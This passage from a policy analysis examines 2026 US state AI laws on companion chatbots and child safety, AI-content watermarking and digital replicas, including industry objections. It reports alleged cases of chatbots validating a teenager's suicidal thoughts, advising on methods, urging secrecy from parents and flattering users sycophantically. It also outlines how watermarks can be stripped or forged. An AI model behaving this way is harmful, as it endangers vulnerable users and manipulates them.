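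Other states might then copy California, as they did after SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that even how California carries out its existing law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. CCIA sees that influence as part of the problem, since companies would face stricter rules everywhere even if state laws stayed consistent.

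## Chatbot laws and the protection of children

Unlike the frontier laws, which guard against disasters that have not yet happened, chatbot laws respond to harm that families say their children have already suffered. According to Tech Policy Press, they were the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, with fourteen new laws by July. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws may have helped by listing child safety among the subjects states could still regulate.

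Legal definitions of *companion chatbot* can cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, as well as the apps the term suggests, such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer users an artificial friend or romantic partner. Much of CCIA's dispute with legislators is about how broad these definitions are.

### The cases behind the laws

*SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists deaths and attacks in which chatbots allegedly played a part. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died after developing a romantic relationship with a chatbot on the same service. Adam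 Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from asking them for help and advised him on methods.

These accounts come mainly from lawsuits, not court findings. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was also one of the bill's authors, so the analysis is not a neutral source. But many other parents also complained. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about chatbots that had pursued romantic relationships with children, encouraged eating disorders or told children to keep secrets from their parents. In one report, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide it. The letter asked for sixteen safeguards, including independent audits and age-appropriate conversations.

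### The common core

State chatbot laws fall into three groups, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026). Some require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person, some regulate companion chatbots, and some restrict chatbots that offer professional services such as therapy.

New York enacted the first companion chatbot law in 2025, as part of its state budget. Pluribus News reported that platforms must repeatedly remind users that they are not communicating with a human, identify users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer them to a crisis service. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed that October, imposes similar duties and adds some for minors. Most of the 2026 laws build on these two, so they share three elements: notice that the chatbot is a machine, a procedure for responding to self-harm,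 and limits on sexual content involving minors.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service, internal productivity tools, video-game characters and standalone voice devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may still be unsure which general-purpose products the law covers. That uncertainty could be expensive, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

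### California's bills: one vetoed, one shelved, one signed

When Newsom signed SB 243, he also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), it would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. A company can make such behavior rare, but it would struggle to show that a general-purpose language model is incapable of it. Newsom feared that the bill could therefore lead to a total ban on minors using these chatbots.

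*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described the result as largely a victory for the technology groups that had lobbied on the bills. Industry had argued that AB 1064 would take away tutoring systems and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, called the veto "deeply disappointing".

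Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to its loopholes and to letting a company help write its own rules, and the two halted the effort. Legislators then put much of the measure's framework into two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. AB 2023 never reached the governor. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119 (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026).

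SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September along with twelve other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators named it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI, whose product Raine's parents blame for his death, supported the bill.

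The table compares the protections for minors in SB 243 with those in the signed text of SB 1119, taken from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When special rules apply | The company knows the user is a minor | The company must determine age or give every user the children's protections |
| Reminders | Every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is AI | Periodic, in language suited to a child |
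| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Memory of past chats | No rule | Off, unless a parent changes it |
| Sexual and romantic content | Measures against explicit images and against urging minors to engage in sexual conduct | Measures against obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romantic interest |
| Risk assessment | None | Before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
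| Independent audit | None | By 2029, then every two years |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages for a child who suffers actual harm |

SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot output. Some are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern. Others concern emotional dependence, such as claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or using praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Companies may show children advertisements based on the current session, but may not sell personal information from the conversation or use it to target advertisements.

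The penalties can be much heavier than the frontier laws' maximum of $1 million for a first violation. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million.

SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws normally do. SB 1119's own rules on chatbot design begin on 1 July 2027. Unless legislators correct this, neither law will require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The self-harm protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force during that period.

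### Where states differ

The bills differ most clearly in how they determine a user's age. SB 1119 relies on a system that another California law, AB 1043, introduces in 2027. A parent who sets up a child's phone or computer enters the child's age, and the device then sends each app only the user's age bracket, which is one of four. Republican-backed bills more often include stronger checks, which are harder for a teenager to evade but usually require more personal information.

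New York's legislature passed a second chatbot bill in June 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* counts a user as a minor only when the company has "actual knowledge" of it. The bill would also require age assurance, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Without that requirement, companies would have an incentive not to ask users' ages. The bill builds on the language of California's vetoed AB 1064, and some children's groups asked California to copy New York's stricter approach to simulated affection and friendship.

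States also differ on who may enforce the rules. California is the outlier because it lets harmed children and their parents sue. A right to sue was the provision that CCIA fought hardest in New Hampshire. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that New York's bill gives the attorney general the final authority to enforce it. Connecticut's SB 5 gives individuals no right to sue over its basic duties for companion chatbots.

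### One teenager in three states

Suppose that in March 2028 a 15-year-old is using a general-purpose chatbot for homework on a phone her parents set up as a child's device. After an hour of help with an essay, she starts to write about feeling hopeless.

Suppose a student in California uses a chatbot for schoolwork, and the app has received a signal from her phone that she is between 13 and 16. If the chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, it probably counts as a companion chatbot under state law, even though she uses it for schoolwork. By default, it can't draw on her earlier conversations or send her push notifications, and her session ends after an hour. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Without one, the limits stay in place even if she hasn't finished her essay.

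If a child expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company determines there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent (provided this doesn't put her at risk of serious harm), connect her directly to the 988 crisis line, or do both. Lecher's report that companies will have to alert parents is therefore slightly too strong, although a company that learns of serious self-harm linked to its chatbot must notify a parent where practicable. If the company fails in these duties and the child suffers serious emotional distress, she or her parents can sue.

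In Connecticut, the company might argue that its product is exempt because it is a productivity tool that the company doesn't market as a companion. If that argument failed, the company would have to detect clear signs of suicide risk and refer her to help. It would also have to give her hourly reminders or a permanent notice, but only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. The attorney general could act if the company failed to meet these duties, but her family couldn't sue under those sections.

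In Utah, which Republicans control, the rules depend more on a chatbot's purpose. MultiState lists Utah among the states that require companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI. It also groups Utah with Illinois and Nevada as states that bar AI from providing therapy independently but allow limited uses under disclosure and privacy conditions. Under those rules, a company whose homework assistant isn't offered as therapy would have to do little beyond disclosing that it is AI. Fiefia's HB 286, which failed, would have also required a child protection plan for the most widely used chatbots.

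### CCIA's objections and the replies

CCIA's main complaint about chatbot bills is that they are too broad. While California was considering SB 243, CCIA (2025) said the bill "casts too wide a net" and would apply strict rules to everyday tools not intended as companions. It added that repeated notices, age verification and audits would be costly without giving users meaningful new protection. Legislators removed the audits from SB 243, and its special rules applied only to users the company knew were minors. A year later, SB 1119 brought back audits and age checks, and CCIA opposed that bill unless legislators amended it.

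CCIA took the same position on an Illinois companion bill, SB 316, in a letter of 22 May (CCIA, 2026). It also raised concerns in the US Senate about a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, in a letter of 3 August (CCIA, 2026). CCIA therefore objects to more than the differences between states' chatbot rules.

The best reply to the objection about breadth is that Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, so a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered his case. The committee also points out that general-purpose chatbots can remember earlier conversations, use emotional language and flatter their users, and that OpenAI's chief executive has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

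The reply is convincing for self-harm procedures but less so for time limits. TechNet, another technology trade group, told the committee that the rules must also suit a 17-year-old who uses a productivity assistant for schoolwork. A one-hour limit may be sensible for simulated romance but irritate a student working on a chemistry project. SB 1119 lets parents change the limit, but that doesn't help a teenager whose parents never link an account.

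CCIA and its allies also warn that teenagers will lose access to useful tools. The Business Council of New York State said that New York's 2026 bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. SB 1119 avoids the wording that led Newsom to veto AB 1064, but it still gives companies a reason to exclude children. A company that bars them must check ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, design rules and audits. Before SB 1119 existed, Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18 after families sued it. Some companies may decide that serving teenagers is not worth the expense, though the largest ones have a strong reason to keep them as future customers.

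NetChoice (2026) objected on privacy grounds that a Pennsylvania bill would force companies to collect sensitive data from all users just to identify the minors. This objection is serious for laws that require identity documents or face scans, but much weaker for California's age signal, which gives an app the user's age bracket but no name or birth date. The signal is less accurate, however, because a teenager who borrows an adult's laptop may be classified as an adult.

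Criticism also comes from outside industry. EPIC, a privacy group, supported chatbot legislation but told Maryland senators in *(Maryland) H.B. 952* that their draft would be ineffective and expose the state to significant litigation risk. It wanted them to amend the bill first.

Critics won changes to SB 1119 between July and September. The July version required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and banned "excessively sycophantic" answers, a standard that industry called subjective. The signed law requires audits every two years and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. It drops punitive damages and replaces the sycophancy standard with the rule on disproportionate praise, which is not much easier to apply. Legislators also removed most of the overlap with SB 243 that TechNet had complained about. Children's advocates gained the bans on simulated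 romance and on encouraging emotional reliance.

### The First Amendment

CCIA's first free speech argument concerns the rights of users. In a letter on a Kentucky bill, HB 227, CCIA cited a 1997 Supreme Court ruling that the government can't reduce adults to reading "only what is fit for children". It argued that a law restricting children's access to harmful content would restrict adults too, and that teenagers also have free speech rights. The argument would apply to a chatbot law that made adults prove their age before using the product.

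Age checks can be constitutional, however. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. But minors have a right to much more of what chatbots offer, such as conversation and homework help, than they do to pornography. A dispute over another Texas law, on app stores, may be more relevant to chatbots. CCIA reports that a court blocked that law, but an appeals court temporarily lifted the block at the state's request. CCIA thinks the law probably violates the First Amendment, a question the appeals court's order doesn't resolve.

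A chatbot company can also argue that its chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech. CCIA and NetChoice had some success with a similar argument about social media in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but most justices agreed that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's editorial choices, even when algorithms carry them out.

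Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection may weaken as a system acts more independently of human decisions. The California committee relies on this idea. Programmers choose the exact text of an ordinary automated message, but nobody at OpenAI chooses the sentences ChatGPT produces in a conversation. The committee also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the government can stop an AI system that is "operating on its own".

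Sunstein also warns that limits on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings, and the committee has a weaker answer to this. A user may have a right to receive information even if the machine has no right to produce it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues add that some developers carefully shape a model's answers to reflect their own views. Courts would then have to decide how much human involvement makes an output someone's speech.

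The committee describes only one ruling on chatbots. In May 2025, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in the family's suit over Sewell Setzer's death and let the case proceed on a product liability theory. The parties have since settled. The ruling came from a trial judge in a suit for damages, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't concern a state chatbot law. In July 2026, the committee was still waiting for an authoritative decision.

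Some parts of SB 1119 look safer from legal challenge than others. The time limits and the ban on push notifications apply whatever the conversation is about, but the rule against disproportionate praise depends on what the chatbot says. The startup group American Innovators Network argued that the earlier ban on sycophancy was so vague that it would invite censorship. If a court struck down the rule on praise, the rest of the law could survive, because legislators made its provisions severable.

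### Evidence of harm

About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily, according to a Minnesota attorney general's report that the committee cites. Even a rare harm could therefore affect many children, but the lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs. They also can't easily show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some of the teenagers may already have been in distress.

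There is stronger evidence for one possible mechanism, sycophancy. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often, on average, than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to take responsibility or repair it. They also trusted such chatbots more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The experiment's results are about personal conflicts, however, and not about suicide.

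Psychiatrists have also described patients who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's data suggest that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That figure covers adults as well as children and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. The psychiatrists have not said that chatbots cause psychosis.

Some users benefit from chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites research in which people reported comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment, often during periods of stress or loneliness. It concluded that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI, especially for children, are unknown. The evidence is good enough to justify a self-harm procedure, which places little burden on users, but it is much weaker for choosing a particular limit on use, such as two hours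 a day.

### Do the safeguards work?

TechNet correctly told California legislators that they had no empirical record to show whether SB 243 was working, but the legislators decided to pass a second law, SB 1119, without waiting for one. Companies don't have to start filing annual reports with the Office of Suicide Prevention under SB 243 until July 2027, and the first audits under SB 1119 may not appear until 2029.

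The companies also have their own safeguards. OpenAI lets parents link to a teenager's account and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. Meta has added parental controls and time limits, and xAI has a children's mode with content filters. The committee's analysis describes these measures but gives no data on whether they have reduced harm.

The most common safeguard, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, may be ineffective. Research cited by the committee suggests that many users already know this when they stop to think, yet still find the relationship meaningful. Reminding these users every hour or every three hours gives them no new information. This supports CCIA's complaint about repeated notices. It also suggests that rules on design, such as those on memory and simulated romance, may be more effective than notices, although nobody has yet measured their effect.

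Users can also get around account bans by opening new accounts. OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged her posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account.

By the time of the attack she was 18, too old for protections that cover only minors. Such protections also would not have covered a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025 after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The group Oakland Privacy asked California legislators to extend SB 1119 to users of every age. The legislators limited most of its protections to children, so adults must rely mainly on SB 243's self-harm protocol and on general liability law.

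## AI-content labels, digital replicas and liability for misuse

When someone uses an AI tool to deceive or exploit another person, CCIA wants the law to "target the individual bad actors" rather than the company that built the tool. Laws on digital replicas mostly take this approach. Laws on AI-content labels instead require the companies whose systems make the content to label it, because people who want to deceive others won't do so themselves.

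### How labels work and how they get lost

A label can be attached to a file or hidden in the content. The main standard for attached labels is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The software that makes an image writes a *manifest*, a record of the image's origin, later edits and any use of AI. It signs the manifest cryptographically and ties it to that exact file. Anyone can then check who signed the manifest and whether the file has changed since.

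Many AI companies already use the C2PA standard. In the upload tests in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), files made with tools from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway carried C2PA metadata. A screenshot creates a new file without this metadata. Re-encoding and most uploads also strip it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Valid metadata is therefore good evidence of where a file came from, but its absence shows very little.

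A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture or sound. The AI system creates it by making many tiny changes that people don't notice, and a detector that knows the pattern calculates how likely the content would be to match it so closely by chance. Heavy cropping or compression can weaken the pattern, and a determined person can remove it. People can also add a false watermark. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes how someone can run a genuine photograph through an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark labeling it as AI-made.

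If a file loses its manifest, an identifier in its watermark can lead to a stored copy of the manifest. A *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the content, can also lead to that copy without a hidden mark, but only if someone has registered the original.

### Why text is harder to mark

Software can watermark an image by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but readers can see every word of a text. A text watermark therefore has to influence which words the model chooses. In one common method, a secret rule sorts the possible next words into two groups, and the model picks from one group more often than it otherwise would.

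If each group contains half of the possible words, a person who doesn't know the rule would pick about 100 favored words in a 200-word passage. A passage with 130 would be strong evidence of a watermark, because chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one in 50,000 passages. In a 20-word message, the same proportion would be 13 favored words, which chance produces about 13 percent of the time. A short post or text message therefore has too few words for a detector to identify a watermark reliably.

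The method also needs the model to have a real choice of words. In *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain that computer code is harder to mark than a story because fewer continuations are possible. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that paraphrasing text marked with the two-group method can remove the watermark.

CCIA said in 2025 that "non-visual content like text or audio" is technically hard to watermark. This is still true of text but no longer of audio. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports a benchmark of openly available tools in which the leading audio watermark, AudioSeal, kept 99.7 percent of its hidden bits after ordinary MP3 compression.

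### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024 and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start to 2 August 2026 to match the European Union's timetable, according to the National Law Review. Josh Becker, the senator behind the act, called this unprecedented coordination between the two governments and compared the labels to a "nutrition list", as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). The dates still differ for systems already on the market, which the European Union gave until 2 December.

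The act at first covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required these systems to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio they generated, give users the option of adding a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting content the system had generated.

Less than two months later, on 30 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote these duties with immediate effect. According to the text published by CalMatters, the main rules are now as follows:

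- **Who must comply:** any company that produces a generative AI system open to the public in California, whatever its number of users. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.
- **The hidden label:** it must identify the company, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also carry a unique identifier and follow widely recognized standards.
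- **Durability:** the label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This and the other label requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible.
- **Checking:** the company must provide a free tool that reads its labels, or direct users to another company's tool.
- **Penalties:** $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. Only public lawyers, such as the attorney general, can sue.

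These California rules don't require labels on text, which is technically the hardest content to label. The European Union's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text as well.

SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabeled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way to learn where content came from. Both points have merit, since few people will upload a picture to a checking tool before sharing it.

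AB 853 is meant to solve this problem through the platforms. From 1 January 2027, social media services, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for standard provenance data and tell users when they find it. They may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host models that don't label their output. Makers of cameras and recorders must offer labels for genuine recordings on devices they first produce for sale from 2028.

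Connecticut's SB 5, which includes a rule on provenance data, was the closest counterpart among the 2026 laws. New York's bill on content labels still awaited the governor's decision. A broader Massachusetts bill, H 81, would have required visible labels on text too and fined people for removing them, but it failed, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

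### Are watermarks easily removed?

CCIA's objection that people can easily remove the marks is true of metadata, but platforms do much of the removal. AB 853, which CCIA cites as an example of a watermarking law, requires them to stop.

Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies benchmarked 25 configurations of image watermarks, with mixed results. Eighteen met the benchmark's standards for licensing and for surviving JPEG compression, and all 18 also withstood resizing, blur and changes in brightness.

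Cropping did more damage. When the researchers kept only the middle half of an image's width and height, readings of several well-known watermarks became no better than guesses, but one called WAM kept 96 percent of its bits. They also tested a watermark and a fingerprint together on images altered in many ways, from light compression to severe crops. At least one of the two still worked on 69 percent of the copies.

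California's law requires the label to carry a unique identifier, which is harder to achieve than a mark that only has to be detected. PixelSeal, the benchmark's best overall image watermark, kept 98.8 percent of its 256 bits after JPEG compression. That was enough to confirm an expected mark in every test image, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32 percent of them. A stronger setting or an error-correcting code can solve this. TrustMark, which has such a code, recovered its full identifier from every compressed image at its default strength, but it failed on heavily cropped images.

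Watermark detectors can also raise false alarms. TrustMark's own detector found a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of images that had none, depending on the version. Photographers could then see genuine work labeled as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only two of the platforms it studied, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered a way to appeal such a mistake. False alarms are much rarer when a detector checks for a specific expected code instead of any watermark.

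None of the watermark tests involved a person trying to remove the mark. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it with software can remove invisible watermarks from its pixels. CCIA is therefore right about people determined to deceive, but its claim is too broad for the ordinary copying and compression that most online images go through.

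Susser and colleagues at Cornell University make the best case for imperfect labels. They concede that watermarks are poor evidence of whether any single item is AI-generated, but argue that removing them takes effort and that even skilled attackers would struggle to do it on a large scale. Watermarks could therefore show how much AI content circulates on a platform, much as wastewater tests track a disease across a city without diagnosing anyone. A music service could estimate how much of its catalog is synthetic even if some uploaders had removed the marks.

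This is a good reason to require labels, but it supports a more modest aim than the one in SB 1000's findings, which is to combat fraud, extortion and election disinformation. The people behind those harms have the most reason to remove a label or use a model that never adds one. Susser and colleagues also warn that watermarks could make legislators complacent, since watermarks cost little and leave harder questions about regulating synthetic content unanswered. Users could become complacent too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cautions that a missing label is not enough to conclude that content is free of AI.

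### The right of publicity and digital replicas

The right of publicity, which is mostly state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity, such as their name, face or voice. Legislators wrote many of these laws with photographs and recordings in mind, so it was often unclear whether they covered imitations. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Her claim rested on judge-made law, because the court held that California's statute protected only her actual voice.

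California closed that gap in 2026 with SB 1111. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), adds digital replicas to the statute's definition of voice and likeness. To qualify, a replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. It must also show something the person never did or materially change the character of a real performance. Someone who knowingly uses a replica to sell or advertise without consent owes $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. A court can also award punitive damages.

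It was already a crime in California to impersonate someone for certain purposes, such as obtaining money. The second part of SB 1111 specifies that impersonation includes using a digital replica with the intent to impersonate someone. The Senate Public Safety Committee's *Digital replicas* (2026) recorded no known opposition to the bill in April, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 1.

SB 11, an earlier bill by the same senator, Angelique Ashby, contained similar rules on publicity and impersonation, but it would also have required AI companies to warn users that misusing their replica tools could be illegal. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. SB 1111 places no duty on the companies that make the tools, so it is close to what CCIA recommends.

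Another bill, SB 1142, did not become law. It would have required large platforms that offer replica tools to let users withdraw access to their own replicas and report unlawful ones, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1142* shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in committee on 14 May.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1050, which requires advertisers to disclose the prominent use of a realistic AI-generated performer who isn't identifiable as a real person. New York has a similar law, but California's applies only to "prominent" uses and also covers voiceovers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

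Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which musicians and record companies supported, goes further than SB 1111.

| | California, as amended by SB 1111 | Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose likeness | Any living person; a separate 2024 law covers dead performers | Any person, living or dead |
| Which uses | On products, or to advertise or sell | The same, and also making a person's voice or likeness available to the public |
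| Main exceptions | News, public affairs, sports and political campaigns | News and sports, and also criticism, satire and parody that the First Amendment protects |
| When the user is liable | For knowing use without consent | For knowing use in advertising, or for publishing with knowledge that the person did not authorize it |
| When the toolmaker is liable | No specific rule | If the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce unauthorized likenesses |

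Suppose a fan posts a fake song in a singer's cloned voice and earns nothing from it. The singer could sue in Tennessee if the fan knew it was unauthorized, but might have no claim in California under SB 1111's civil rules, because the fan isn't selling or advertising anything.

The same limit affects the victims Ashby had in mind. She said the lack of a comprehensive law on non-consensual deepfake images leaves victims "with no remedy", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A teenager whose classmates share a fake nude image of her usually can't show a commercial use, so she has to rely on other laws against sexual deepfakes.

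### The user, the developer and the platform

CCIA's two principles on liability can conflict. CCIA argues that developers and deployers should not be liable for users' acts, but also that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, who is not always the user.

The case for holding the *user* responsible is that the user chooses the victim, knows whether the victim agreed and decides what to do with the result. SB 1111 therefore requires knowing use for a civil claim and intent to impersonate for a crime. But a victim may not be able to find an anonymous user, and a teenager or a fraudster abroad may be unable or unwilling to pay.

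A developer can't know how each customer will use a general-purpose image or voice model, and making it pay for every misuse could drive useful products off the market. But it can take some precautions more cheaply than anyone else, such as labeling output or asking for proof of consent before cloning a voice. The AI Transparency Act requires the first of these. A company that fails to label its content breaks the law even if it didn't know of the failure, but it owes nothing under the act for what a user does with labeled content.

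The act does use a knowledge standard when one company licenses its system to another. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee must fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the attorney general. The provider has no duty to monitor its licensees.

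TechNet, a technology trade group, welcomed the focus on hidden labels but argued that providers could still face liability for content their business customers create. It asked for an exemption for business uses, but the final text doesn't include one. TechNet's concern seems overstated, since the act penalizes missing labels and other breaches of its rules, not what the content shows.

CCIA's rule against developer liability is weakest for tools built for a harmful purpose. "Nudification" sites turn photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Such sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a lawsuit cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Their operators know what the tools are for, profit from them and can stop the harm by closing the sites. Tennessee's primary-purpose test could cover such an operator, but it would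 probably not cover a general image editor that someone misuses. CCIA could accept this distinction and keep its main point by treating the operator as one of the bad actors.

A platform can limit the spread of a deepfake but often can't tell whether the person shown consented, so laws tend to make it liable only once it knows of the problem. Under the California statute that SB 1111 amended, a newspaper, broadcaster or other advertising medium is liable for an unlawful advertisement only if its owners or employees knew that the use was unauthorized. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

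A 2024 California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive content in the months before an election, but courts blocked it. Courts also blocked a second law that targeted the people who distribute such material, so targeting users rather than platforms does not by itself protect a deepfake law from constitutional challenge.

### A bill on what chatbots tell customers

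CCIA warns about liability proposals in its 2026 release but doesn't name any. Massachusetts's S 264 was one bill on liability for AI outputs, though it concerned deployers rather than developers. It would have given a conversation with a company's chatbot the same legal force as one with an employee. If an online store's chatbot promised a refund, the store would have been bound as if a clerk had promised it. The bill failed in the 2025–26 session, according to Steptoe.

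CCIA's argument about bad actors doesn't apply well here, because the customer has done nothing wrong. The store is also best placed to prevent the mistake, since it chose the chatbot and can test it. Existing law may already make the store liable without a new statute. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares.

Making the model's developer pay as well would be harder to justify, because a developer that supplies a model to thousands of stores doesn't write their refund policies. The developer might share the blame if it had hidden a known defect, an exception that CCIA's position on deliberate flaws seems to allow.

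### A fraud with a cloned voice

Fraudsters have already stolen large sums with deepfakes. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake.

Suppose something similar happens by telephone in California in February 2027. A fraudster takes a recording of a chief executive's conference speech and clones her voice with a commercial service. He then calls the company's bookkeeper and asks for an urgent payment of $400,000 to a new supplier. The bookkeeper recognizes the voice and sends the money.

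The fraudster is guilty of fraud, and SB 1111 makes clear that using the cloned voice also counts as impersonation. The company can sue him for its loss if it can find him. The chief executive probably can't sue him for violating her right of publicity, because he didn't use her voice on a product or in an advertisement.

**The voice service** had to put a hidden label in the audio under the AI Transparency Act. The act doesn't make it responsible for the fraud if it did so. Without the label, it could owe the state $5,000 a day, but the act gives the company no claim for its $400,000. Tennessee's rule on toolmakers probably wouldn't apply either if most customers used the service lawfully, for example to narrate audiobooks.

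**The telephone company** has no duty to look for the label, because California's definition of a large online platform excludes telecommunications services.

The phone call might have removed the label anyway. Kazempourradi and colleagues converted watermarked audio to the narrow range of sound that a traditional phone line carries, and back. The standard version of AudioSeal kept 99.9 percent of the watermark's bits, but with the streaming version, recovering the bits was no better than guessing. Even with a perfect watermark, the bookkeeper would have had to record the caller and run a checking tool before paying.

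The company could have prevented the loss more cheaply than anyone else, by requiring staff to confirm any large payment by calling a known number. Neither the label law nor the replica law requires this.

The label would be more useful after the call. If the company had recorded the call and the watermark had survived, investigators could learn which service made the audio and when, and ask a court to order the service to hand over any matching account records. That would help hold the fraudster responsible, as CCIA wants, but it depends on the duty California placed on the developer. Investigators could not trace the audio this way if the fraudster had run an open model on his own computer with the labeling code removed.

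## What differing state laws cost

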